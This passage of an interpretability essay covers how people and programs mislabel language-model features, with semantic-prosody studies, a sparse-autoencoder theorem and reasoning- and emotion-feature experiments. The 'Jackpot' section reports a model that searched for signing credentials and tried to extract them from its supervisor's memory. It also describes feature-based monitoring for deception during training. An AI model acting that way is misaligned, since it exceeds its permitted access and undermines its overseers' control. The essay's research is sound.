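| "causes" or "produces" endocrination | 405 | Share who called it bad | 72.9% | 48.5% |
| Legislation that "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families | 601 | How much the families would like it (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| The same legislation | 601 | The legislator's chance of re-election (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 5.3 |
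| An "utterly" or "totally" changed man | 651 | Warmth, competence and whether the change was good (standardised) | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| A bank that will "lend" or "loan" more than money | 607 | Liking for the slogan (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 2.99 |

The effect for the legislator is very large, probably because "additional work" can mean jobs or chores. Work that legislation "produced" sounds like employment, while work that it "caused" sounds like paperwork. Readers may have used the verb to choose between these meanings, then based their rating on the meaning they chose. One could still attribute that choice to the words that usually accompany each verb, but this process differs from a bad tone spreading to a neutral outcome. The differences for "utterly" and "lend" are much smaller. The comparison for "utterly" may also understate the effect, because Hauser and Schwarz treat "totally" as having no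 prosody, while the earlier work that Bednarek summarises found that it, too, tends to occur with negative words.

Semantic prosody also affected what people wrote. They used more negative words when completing "The new supervisor caused…" than when completing "The new supervisor produced…". In another experiment, single heterosexual women read men's dating profiles. They were more interested in men whose profiles contained words that usually appear in positive contexts than in men whose profiles used synonyms that don't, and less interested when the words usually appear in negative contexts.

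When people rate such words directly, the tone largely disappears. In published ratings on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), "cause" averaged 5.13, almost exactly in the middle. Hauser (2017), in *Meaning and the Situated Mind*, reports that people regard "cause" and "produce" as synonyms. A widely used program for measuring the tone of texts also classifies "cause" as a neutral word about thinking, because its makers built its word lists from human judgments. Programs that learn from the surrounding words do detect the tone. When Hauser and Schwarz tested word2vec, a program that represents each word by the contexts it occurs in, "cause" came out strongly negative and "restore" moderately positive.

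### Associations without reflection

Readers of the endocrination sentence could have reasoned that the writer would have chosen another verb if the outcome were good, or the verb could have brought bad things to mind without any such reasoning. Hauser and Schwarz used evaluative priming to separate these explanations. A verb appears on a screen for a fifth of a second, followed by a target that the participant must classify as positive or negative as fast as possible. Earlier research had shown that people classify "happiness" faster after "love" than after "hate". The task leaves participants little time to wonder about anyone's choice of words and gives them no statement to interpret.

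The verbs that usually appear with positive words were "gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide". Those that usually appear with negative words were "cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle". Eight control verbs had matching pleasantness ratings but did not usually appear with the same kind of words. In one experiment, 78 students classified nouns such as "sunshine" and "greed", none of which was a strong collocate of the verbs. In another, 89 students classified pictures, including puppies and cockroaches, and the researchers added verbs whose own meaning is plainly good or bad. The table shows how many milliseconds longer people took, on average, when the verb did not match the noun or picture in tone.

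| Verb shown first | Negative nouns | Positive nouns | Negative pictures | Positive pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly good or bad | – | – | 43 | 48 |
| Good or bad company only | 16 | 26 | 46 | 37 |
| Control | −4 | −21 | 13 | −8 |

With pictures, verbs that are good or bad only by association with the words they usually appear with had about the same effect as verbs that are good or bad in themselves. The control verbs did not have this effect, so small differences in rated pleasantness are unlikely to explain it. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a word's usual company has some effect on readers, which a concordance could not show.

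It comes from only four verbs in each group, however, so one unusual verb can matter a good deal. The −21 in the table means that people classified positive nouns faster after the supposedly negative control verbs, a statistically reliable difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. "Ease" is also unusual in its group. Its collocates are bad, but Partington and Bednarek regard the verb itself as favourable. It could therefore have settled whether readers respond to the surrounding words or to the attitude the verb expresses, but the published averages combine it with the other three verbs.

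Hauser and Schwarz acknowledge other limits. They used verbs whose company already differed, rather than changing a word's company and testing whether its associations changed too. The influence could therefore run the other way, with people putting "cause" next to bad things because they already associate it with them. The neutral ratings and the reaction times came from different people, so the experiments do not show that the same person rates a word as neutral and reacts to it as negative. People might also hesitate to report a word's tone, although they seem unlikely to be embarrassed about "cause".

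It is also not known how many words behave this way. Hauser and Schwarz made a rough estimate from 13,772 words with published ratings. They looked for words whose collocates were, on average, pleasant or unpleasant by at least a tenth of the scale, and whose own rating differed from that average by at least the same amount. They found 307 candidates, or about 2 percent. The procedure did not require the word itself to be neutral, so some of the 307 could be words like "relief", which are pleasant but usually appear near unpleasant words. It also treats each word's collocates as the same for everybody. Scientists, second-language speakers and doctors have all read and heard different sentences, and Hauser and Schwarz suggest that a patient may hear a warning in a verb that a doctor meant neutrally.

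A word's usual company can have an effect even when it is neither good nor bad. Hauser and Schwarz describe research on organisations' names which found that "African American" occurs more often near talk of equality, and "Black" near talk of discrimination. People concerned with equality donated more to organisations with "African American" in the name, and people concerned with discrimination donated more to those with "Black".

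### From words to labels

People thus respond to the words that usually surround a word, but when asked what it means, they give only its dictionary meaning. In the University of Michigan's *Word choice*, Hauser described such words as having a meaning "that we don't often think about". People who label features make the same kind of report. Someone who reads twenty passages containing "cause" may write "causal verbs" and leave out that nearly every passage is about harm, because they don't consider harm part of the verb's meaning. A labeller could also come away with an impression of danger and name the feature after that, without noticing that the impression came from the surrounding words.

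Hauser and Schwarz showed this for judgments about words, not for people labelling features. Their participants read a sentence or two, or saw a verb for a fifth of a second. A labeller compares many passages and has time to reconsider, which might weaken the effect, though seeing the same negative contexts twenty times might strengthen it. Neutral cases, like the 18 percent Stubbs found, can be used to check a particular label. If the feature is just as active where a magnet causes a current to flow as where smoking causes cancer, then harm often appears alongside the feature but isn't part of its meaning.

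## Two opposite mistakes in reading exemplar phrases

A labeller who works from exemplars can make two opposite mistakes. A literal-reading mistake is naming a feature after what its exemplar phrases say when it responds to the situation they usually mark. A situation-reading mistake is naming it after the situation when it responds to the wording. Suppose every exemplar contains "I'm sorry for your loss". The exemplars would be the same whether the feature responds to bereavement or to the words "sorry for". In the first case, the label "apologies" would be a literal-reading mistake. In the second, the label "bereavement" would be a situation-reading mistake, and the feature would also be active on "sorry for the delay".

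### "Jackpot"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a feature that activates on phrases like "jackpot". The feature was also active in an episode unrelated to gambling. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The feature became more active as the model succeeded at intermediate steps.

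A jackpot is literally a gambling prize, so a labeller might call the feature "gambling". Anthropic calls it "reward-discovery", and the episode supports that reading, because "gambling" doesn't explain why the feature was active there, let alone why it strengthened with progress. The episode is weaker evidence against the possibility that the feature responds to wording, because a model that is making progress may also write more of the exclamations people use when they find something, and these could activate the feature by themselves. A success that the model reported in flat language would be a better test. Anthropic does describe other features that were active when the text mentioned nothing their labels refer to, so features in this model can evidently activate without the matching words.

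### "Video" and "on"

In a project for the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, a language model with tools for running experiments, to label features of Gemma 2. The exemplars for one feature suggested "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word alone would activate the feature, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence, not video in general. Labelling it "video" would therefore have been a literal-reading mistake. But the music-video sentences show only that the word is not enough to activate the feature. To test whether the word is necessary, the agent would also need sentences about recorded evidence that don't contain it, such as one about a taped phone call played in court.

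Delphi, a widely used labelling program, attributed another feature's activation to the preposition "on". Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the feature responded to nouns related to television. Delphi had named a collocate of the activating words, since programmes are on television, on a channel or on air. This is a mistake about which words matter, so it fits neither definition exactly, but it has the same cause, because the activating words and their collocate appeared together in the exemplars. "On" is also so common in English that finding it in every exemplar is weak evidence that it activates the feature. Testing the feature on "The keys are on the table" and "The television broke" would have distinguished between the two explanations.

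Situation-reading mistakes happen too. Researchers had taken some features for signs of reasoning, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that inserting a few typical words into unrelated text was often enough to activate them. A feature examined in *SAEExplainer* (2026) may be another case. Neuronpedia labels it as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its standard code objects, activated it strongly. The original label was too broad, and if the feature responds only to those code names, it was also a situation-reading mistake. Testing the feature on an ordinary English paragraph about Dart, with no code in it, could show whether it does.

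Some features activate only on a particular word in a particular setting. Neuronpedia labels one such feature as third-person singular verbs, but *SAEExplainer* traces it to the word "Hates" in film titles. Either "the word 'hates'" or "film titles" alone would be too broad a label.

### Separating the phrase from the situation

To separate a phrase from its usual situation, a tester can write passages with both, with only the phrase, with only the situation, and with neither. The table shows these four kinds of passage for the "jackpot" feature. All the passages and activations are invented, and each of the last three columns shows one possible result.

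| Passage | Phrase | Reward found | Wording only | Situation only | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had searched for an hour when she opened the bottom drawer and hit the jackpot. Every missing receipt was there. | yes | yes | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| The lottery's rules explain how to share the prize when two tickets hit the jackpot. | yes | no | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| She had searched for an hour when she opened the bottom drawer. Every missing receipt was there. | no | yes | 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
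| The lottery's rules explain how to share the prize when two tickets have the same numbers. | no | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As with "once upon a time", exemplars usually resemble the top row, so only the other rows can distinguish the results. If the feature were also active in the bottom row, it would probably respond to gambling as a topic rather than to the word "jackpot".

Three numbers summarise each result. Let *a* be the average activation for one kind of passage, with two subscripts that are 1 for present and 0 for absent, the phrase first and the situation second. Then

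$$\text{Phrase effect}=\frac{(a_{11}-a_{01})+(a_{10}-a_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{Situation effect}=\frac{(a_{11}-a_{10})+(a_{01}-a_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{Interaction}=a_{11}-a_{10}-a_{01}+a_{00}$$

The phrase effect is the average rise in activation when the phrase is added, and the situation effect is the average rise when the situation is added. The interaction is the extra activation when both are present, beyond what each adds alone.

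| Invented result | Phrase effect | Situation effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Situation only | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Both needed | 3.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

The interaction is important when the two effects are similar. A feature that needs both the phrase and the situation has two moderate effects, but so does a feature for which either is enough. If the activations were 8, 8, 8 and 0, for example, both effects would be 4 and the interaction would be −8 instead of 7. The label would then need to join the phrase and the situation with "or" instead of "and".

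A real test would use many passages of each kind, because any single passage brings its own vocabulary. It would also need to put the situation before the phrase, because the activation on "jackpot" cannot depend on later text. The phrase should have the same form throughout, since "Jackpot" at the start of a sentence may be a different token from "jackpot" mid-sentence.

Parts of this design are already in use. The music-video sentences correspond to the second row of the table. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent can also write pairs of passages that differ only in the suspected element, as in the first and third rows, and look for passages that would disprove its current label.

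### Idiom, quotation, fiction and irony

Sometimes it is hard to say whether the situation is present. Someone who finds lost receipts has hit the jackpot only as an idiom, but they have still found a reward, just like someone who hits a literal jackpot on a slot machine. A gambler's win therefore doesn't show which reading is right, so the table uses lottery rules, where the literal phrase occurs but nobody wins anything.

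When a text quotes a phrase, the tester has to decide whose situation counts. A dictionary entry for "hit the jackpot" contains the phrase, but nobody finds anything. If a reporter quotes a treasure hunter saying it, the treasure hunter has found something, but the reporter hasn't. The same problem arises in fiction. If a model writes a story about a burglar who opens a safe full of gold, the burglar finds a reward, but the model doesn't.

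Anthropic met these cases when it used features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. It flagged transcripts in which a feature for something like deception was unusually active (in the top 1 percent of a comparison set). High activation alone did not show that the model was doing what the label described, so Anthropic discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Similarly, the label "reward discovery" does not specify whose reward it is. To find out, a tester would have to compare cases where the burglar succeeds with cases where the model does.

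Research on emotions suggests this comparison is worth making. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, rather than continuously tracking the emotional state of any one character, including the assistant the model was playing.

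An ironic speaker deliberately uses a phrase in a situation it doesn't fit, as in "The car won't start, it's raining and my phone is dead. I've really hit the jackpot." If the feature is inactive here, the wording is not enough to activate it. If it is active, the result is harder to interpret, because the feature could be responding to the wording or to the idea of good luck, which the irony depends on. A second ironic passage without the phrase, such as one that ends "Today couldn't be going any better," would help distinguish the two. The mishaps have to come first in both passages, or the model will process the key words before there is any sign of irony.

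### Taking the words away

Sofroniew and colleagues came closest to running the full test in their research on emotions. They derived their directions from stories instead of an SAE, but the same question arises of whether a direction responds to the wording or the situation. They wrote 12 prompts meant to suggest an emotion without naming it, including one from a user whose dog had died that morning after fourteen years. The direction for the intended emotion generally matched the model's activity well. But a prompt can omit an emotion's name and still include words that usually accompany it. The prompt for "loving" contains the word "grateful", and the one for "guilty" ends with "I feel terrible."

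*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much this remaining vocabulary can reveal. A language model wrote stories about 12 emotions and was told never to name a story's emotion or use a direct synonym. Barenholtz then reduced each story to the average of its words' vectors, which are lists of numbers that record which other words each word tends to occur with. This discards word order and everything that depends on context, but the averages were still enough to assign 41 to 51 percent of new stories to the right emotion, compared with about 8 percent for guessing.

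The third passage in the "jackpot" table has the same weakness, because "searched" and "missing" are typical of texts in which somebody finds something. A feature for that vocabulary would look like a feature for discovery. A passage with nearly all the same words but no reward would check this: "She had searched for an hour when she opened the bottom drawer. Every missing receipt was still missing."

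Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", changing only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. Activation along the emotion directions changed with the dose. Because the wording hardly changed, this is much better evidence that a direction tracks the situation. Barenholtz names such graded examples, along with steering, as the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

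*Whether, Not Which* (2026) uses 80 passages with explicit emotion words, 96 that convey emotion only through events and behaviour, and 96 neutral ones. These cover three of the four combinations of emotion and emotion words. The missing one is emotion words without the emotion, as in a sports report about the boxer Tyson Fury. Its successor, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), expands the set to 480 items because, it argues, the collections most used in this research all mark the emotion with words. It reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models separated emotional passages from neutral ones perfectly, even without emotion words. This worked from early layers, where the model has done relatively little to combine words in context, so some of the success may come from the remaining vocabulary.

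An emotion label can also be too literal. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that a direction named "desperation" might track a situation, such as running out of options, and match the emotion only because people describe such situations in emotional language. In one set of episodes in the Mythos system card, the direction's activity rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a shortcut, which is what we would expect whether the direction tracks the emotion or the situation. Peiris suggests applying the emotion directions and the SAE features to the same episodes to see whether the two kinds of evidence agree.

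### When the exemplars come from another corpus

An easier way to separate a phrase from its usual company is to take exemplars from a different kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this with BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its final layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from online novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A labeller who had only one of these corpora would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

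Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators read sets of ten top sentences from four corpora, and counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, but also in 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions. They both found one in only 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The annotators were therefore mostly seeing real similarities, but a similarity among the top sentences did not show that the direction stood for anything.

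Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. BERT represents sentences from different corpora in different regions, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each corpus. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten tend to resemble each other whatever the direction. People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Some directions did stay related to particular words. When neurons were paired with common words, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased in about a quarter of pairs in any one corpus, but in only 1.9 percent of pairs in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several corpora.

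Later researchers have disagreed about how far the problem extends. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token are less vulnerable, since they should do the same thing in any context. The paper also took its top passages from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, but it concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text. Paulo and colleagues found that many SAE features were less active on a different corpus, but that those still active were about as interpretable as before. This is reassuring about the features, but it doesn't show that their labels still apply in a new corpus. Neuron 221 was easy to interpret in three corpora, but its interpretation was different in each.

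van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the labels directly. They had a language model label the same SAE features from four sources. The table shortens the labels for two of them, one from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and one from the larger Apertus-8B.

| Source of exemplars | Label for the Pythia feature | Label for the Apertus feature |
|---|---|---|
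| The Pile | Bacterial species, often in infections | Titles, headings and opening sentences |
| C4, a collection of web pages | Diseases, viruses and bacteria | The end of a phrase |
| Wikipedia | Diseases, infections and medical conditions | Passive constructions with "by" |
| Computer code from GitHub | Computer viruses | Assembly-language source code |

van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the Pythia feature represents a broad idea of a virus or infection. If so, its content stayed the same while its company changed from medicine to computing, and each label described only part of it. The labels for the Apertus feature have no obvious common idea. The last of them may reflect the corpus more than the feature. Of the four features that van der Ben and colleagues use to illustrate a change of corpus, three received labels about assembly language, a low-level programming language, when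 the exemplars came from code. Those three come from two different models and had little in common elsewhere.

A label can also still fit when the dataset changes. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) labelled a feature of Llama 3.1 as a sign of unsupported statements, using a dataset built to study them, and found that the top passages from the SAE's general training text fitted the same description. The description also predicted activation fairly well on 24 new passages (correlation 0.67), but these came from the original dataset. The evidence from the general training text was a reading of its top passages, the same kind of evidence that had misled people about neuron 221.

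A new corpus changes topic, style and vocabulary at once, so it can show that a label is too narrow but not why. It is more useful when the tester chooses it to test a particular doubt about the label. For the "jackpot" feature, lottery news would use the phrase literally, though many of the stories would be about winners. Laboratory notebooks would supply discoveries reported in plain language.

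## Why sparse features often follow typical cues

Language models that reason in writing often put "wait" just before they recheck a step. A feature for the word and a feature for the rechecking would have nearly the same exemplars, so a labeller could easily confuse them. Training a sparse autoencoder may also be more likely to produce the feature for the word. One feature can represent the word because it is the same every time, while rechecking may need many features because a model can do it by working backwards, trying a small case or rereading the question. Researchers who look for rechecking may then mostly find features for its usual wording, and naming those after the behaviour would be a situation-reading mistake.

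### A fixed cue and a varied behaviour

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* makes this argument precise with a small mathematical model. It treats the activity at a token of reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**₁ is the direction for the cue, such as "wait", and *a* is its constant strength. The vector **g** stands for whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It has a coordinate in each of *k* − 1 other directions, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(*k* − 1), so its expected squared length is 1 whatever the value of *k*. The paper calls squared length "energy", so the cue has energy *a*² and the varied part has energy *b*² on average.

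All the directions are at right angles to one another, and the autoencoder already has a feature for each. The sparse code **z** is the set of activations that minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}-\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

The columns of **W** are the directions, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values.

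Because the directions are at right angles, each activation is a separate problem. If **h** has coordinate *x* in some direction, the best activation *z* minimises (*x* − *z*)² + λ|*z*|. For positive *z*, the slope of this cost is 2(*z* − *x*) + λ, which is zero at *z* = *x* − λ/2. Negative coordinates are the mirror image, and if *x* is within λ/2 of zero, the best activation is zero. Mathematicians call the resulting rule soft thresholding:

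$$z=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max\!\left(|x|-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

Suppose that *a* = *b* = 1, λ = 0.4 and the varied part has 100 directions. The cue and the varied part then have the same energy. The threshold λ/2 is 0.2, so the cue's activation is 0.8. A typical coordinate of the varied part is only 1/√100 = 0.1, which is below the threshold, so its activation is zero. Representing that coordinate in full would add 0.04 to the penalty and remove only 0.01 of error, whereas representing the cue in full would add 0.4 and remove 1.

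Theorem 3.1 puts an upper limit on how much of the varied part's energy survives on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[z_2^2+\dots+z_k^2\right]\le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}\qquad\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The quantity *u* is the threshold divided by the typical size of a coordinate. In the example, *u* is 2 and the limit is 5.4 percent, while an exact formula in the proof gives about 1.2 percent. The cue keeps 80 percent of its size, which is 64 percent of its energy. The table shows the effect of dividing the same energy among fewer or more directions.

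| Directions in the varied part | Typical coordinate | *u* | Theorem's limit on surviving energy | Exact surviving energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | over 100% (no limit) | 72% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

When the varied part has only one direction, it survives slightly better than the cue, so the model has no bias against reasoning as such. The loss comes from dividing the varied part's energy among many directions. With 400 directions, all of its activations are zero at about 39 of every 40 tokens.

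Many newer autoencoders keep only the *K* largest activations instead of using an L1 penalty. The paper proves a similar limit for these, but that limit is informative only with far more directions. If an autoencoder keeps 20 activations and the varied part has 4,000 directions, at most about 10 percent of the energy survives. With 100 directions, the formula gives no limit.

The model is much simpler than a real autoencoder. Its directions are at right angles, although a real dictionary has too many features for them all to be at right angles, and its activations can be negative. It also starts from a perfect dictionary, which rules out missing directions as the cause of the loss but leaves out training, when a real autoencoder finds its directions.

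The most important assumption is that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If rechecking added a fixed direction of its own, soft thresholding would keep that direction just as it keeps the cue. The theorem covers only the case where reasoning has no constant part of its own, and only experiments can show whether it has one. The paper therefore describes the value of its theory as motivational.

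### Inserting a few words

The researchers began with the usual way of finding features for a behaviour, which is to compare activations on texts with and without it. Their reasoning texts were written solutions to hard mathematics problems or worked answers to general questions, and their ordinary texts came from the Pile. They cut each text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed mainly in model, layer and dataset.

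For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these tokens, or one or two short phrases, into 500 ordinary texts and compared the activations with those on 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens or phrases and counted the one with the largest effect.

In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded, meaning they reached a *d* of at least 0.2. Chance would rarely produce a *d* that high with so many texts, even in eight tries, but it is still a small effect. Between 23 and 66 percent reached 0.8, the usual standard for a large effect. The table gives four configurations, including one from the extra tests on older models.

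| Model and reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium | Small | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, middle layer, general questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The models differ too much for a single percentage to describe reasoning features in general. The size of the response also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In the Gemma 3 12B configuration, the inserted words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. A few very high activations can dominate a mean, so the words probably reproduced the strongest responses better than the typical ones.

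The test also shows only that the words are enough to activate the feature, which doesn't mean the feature stands for the words. A model that reads "wait" in the middle of a recipe may predict a correction, and a feature for predicted corrections would then be active too. In the same Gemma 3 12B configuration, however, putting the words at the start of the text, where there is nothing yet to correct, was the best method for 70 percent of the features.

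### Searching for counterexamples

In the main configurations, 364 features showed little or no response to the inserted words. The researchers examined up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each feature's strongest tokens and some of its strongest passages, and asked what the feature responded to. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted its guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages.

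Suppose Gemini wrote a review of a coffee machine using the suspected phrases, and reworded a proof in plain language. Under the rules of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the review would count as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts. The proof would count if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

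None of the 248 features passed, and neither did any of 117 others from three more models. For example, feature 4010 of Gemma 3 4B was active on a passage about sharing nine cookies among three friends, which included the words "I need to identify". It was also strongly active on a text that began "First, I need to wipe the table", but not on a rewrite of the cookie passage that just said to divide the cookies by three. These examples support Gemini's conclusion that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to".

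Other cases are less clear. Gemini offered one text as free of reasoning, but it describes someone assembling a bookshelf who works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is a modest piece of reasoning. Another feature was active on a passage whose writer considers how to approach the ethics of AI and decides to start with the training data. Gemini's rewrite gives only the conclusion, that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so even a true reasoning feature might have been inactive on it. The activations were measured, but Gemini wrote the texts, classified them as involving reasoning or not, and gave the final verdict. An independent judge might have rejected some of the counterexamples.

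The definition of a reasoning feature is also strict. The feature must be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that contains the typical phrases, and stable when the wording changes. The search could run for up to ten rounds, or 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so a feature that was right 94 percent of the time could be expected to fail about three of them. But the search took a median of two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind, so the failures were not rare. Running the same search on a feature with an undisputed meaning would help show how often the procedure rejects a good one.

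The search also tested features one at a time, so the paper does not rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. The theorem gives a reason to expect something similar, since the varied part remains in the model's activity when the sparse code drops it. The researchers found signs that their candidate features reflected patterns specific to particular datasets. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had only 11 to 32 in common.

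### When steering improves the answers

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached a more favourable conclusion about features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. They chose ten words typical of its reasoning, like "perhaps" and "alternatively". They scored each feature on how much of its activation fell near these words, from two tokens before to three after, and lowered the scores of features that responded to only a few of the ten. They read the exemplars of the 200 highest scorers and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

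They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the best feature raised the score by 2.2 percentage points, and another lengthened the reasoning by 20.5 percent. The table shows these two features and the one that did best on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The scores come from a majority vote over four answers.

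| Feature steered | MATH-500 score | Average tokens | AIME 2024 score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3,900 | 53.3% | 12,400 |
| 4395 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 56.7% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 56.7% | 14,100 |
| 61104 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 66.7% | 12,000 |

The gain of 2.2 points is 11 problems out of 500. It is probably somewhat inflated, because Galichin and colleagues had picked most of the features for this stage by their results on MATH-500. They didn't use the AIME results to choose features, but the largest gain there is only four problems. Feature 61104 produced that gain with slightly shorter reasoning than usual, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

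Steering a feature may improve a model's answers whether the feature represents rechecking or just the word "wait", so the improvement alone doesn't show which it represents. If the feature represents the word, steering makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has learned to recheck its work after "wait" will then do so. Steering the model while preventing it from writing the usual cue words could help separate the two explanations. If the model still rechecked its work more often, the feature would be doing more than producing the cue.

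Galichin and colleagues have other evidence that is harder to explain by words alone. They trained an autoencoder on the base model, which had no reasoning training, and then trained the autoencoder further under different conditions. When they gave the base model reasoning texts, only 4 percent of the 46 features appeared. When they gave the reasoning model ordinary texts, none did. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning texts, 51 or 60 percent appeared, depending on the order of the steps. A plain detector for "wait" should have appeared in the base model too, since it processed the same words. Many of the 46 features therefore seem to depend on something reasoning training added, though this could be a new way of using the cue. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would miss a feature whose direction had changed during training.

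The word-insertion study used an autoencoder from this work. Of the top 100 features the study selected, 77 responded to inserted words in the mathematics configuration and 59 in the other. None of the 40 it examined further passed the search. But its top 100 may not include the 46, so the two sets of results may be about largely different features.

It also steered three features of Gemma 3 12B and found no gains. With one of them, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. That is worse than guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general, and the drop is weak evidence about what the feature stood for.

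### Features that occur together

If several features share a meaning, they should be active together more often than chance predicts. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 by comparing observed and expected co-occurrence counts, as linguists do for collocations. Two independent features that are each active on 1 percent of a million tokens should both be active on about 100 of them. Many pairs occurred together much less often than expected, and some much more often.

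One cluster in GPT-2 small had eight features, all apparently for days of the week. Seven of them each stood for one day. The eighth also looked like a Tuesday feature, and its exemplars were mostly Tuesdays. But in combination with the other seven, it marked the name of any day that had no space in front of it. A labeller who examined it alone would have had no reason to suspect this. The feature's apparent meaning again comes from its usual company, which here consists of other features.

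In Gemma 2, a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" were both active on intermediate amounts. "Some of" was stronger for "many of", and "all of" was stronger for "almost all of". The meaning depended on the relative strength of the two features, which can't be learned from either label. These examples make it more plausible that a behaviour could be spread over several features, although spelling and quantity are much simpler than reasoning. The clusters also became smaller and less common in larger dictionaries, so a dictionary with millions of features may have fewer clusters.

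Co-occurrence can also affect which features training produces. Suppose a cue and a behaviour always occur together, and their directions are at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same activity with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, so the penalty favours the merged feature. If the cue later appears alone, its overlap with the merged direction is half that of the cue and behaviour together. A tester who inserted the cue into ordinary text would see a clear response and might wrongly conclude that the feature stood for the cue alone.

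### Training on the order of text

Some researchers trace the preference for cues to another part of the training. An ordinary autoencoder treats each token as a separate example, in no particular order. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this favours shallow features, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. The subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change quickly. They therefore reserve 20 percent of the features for slowly changing content and add a term to the training objective that applies only to these:

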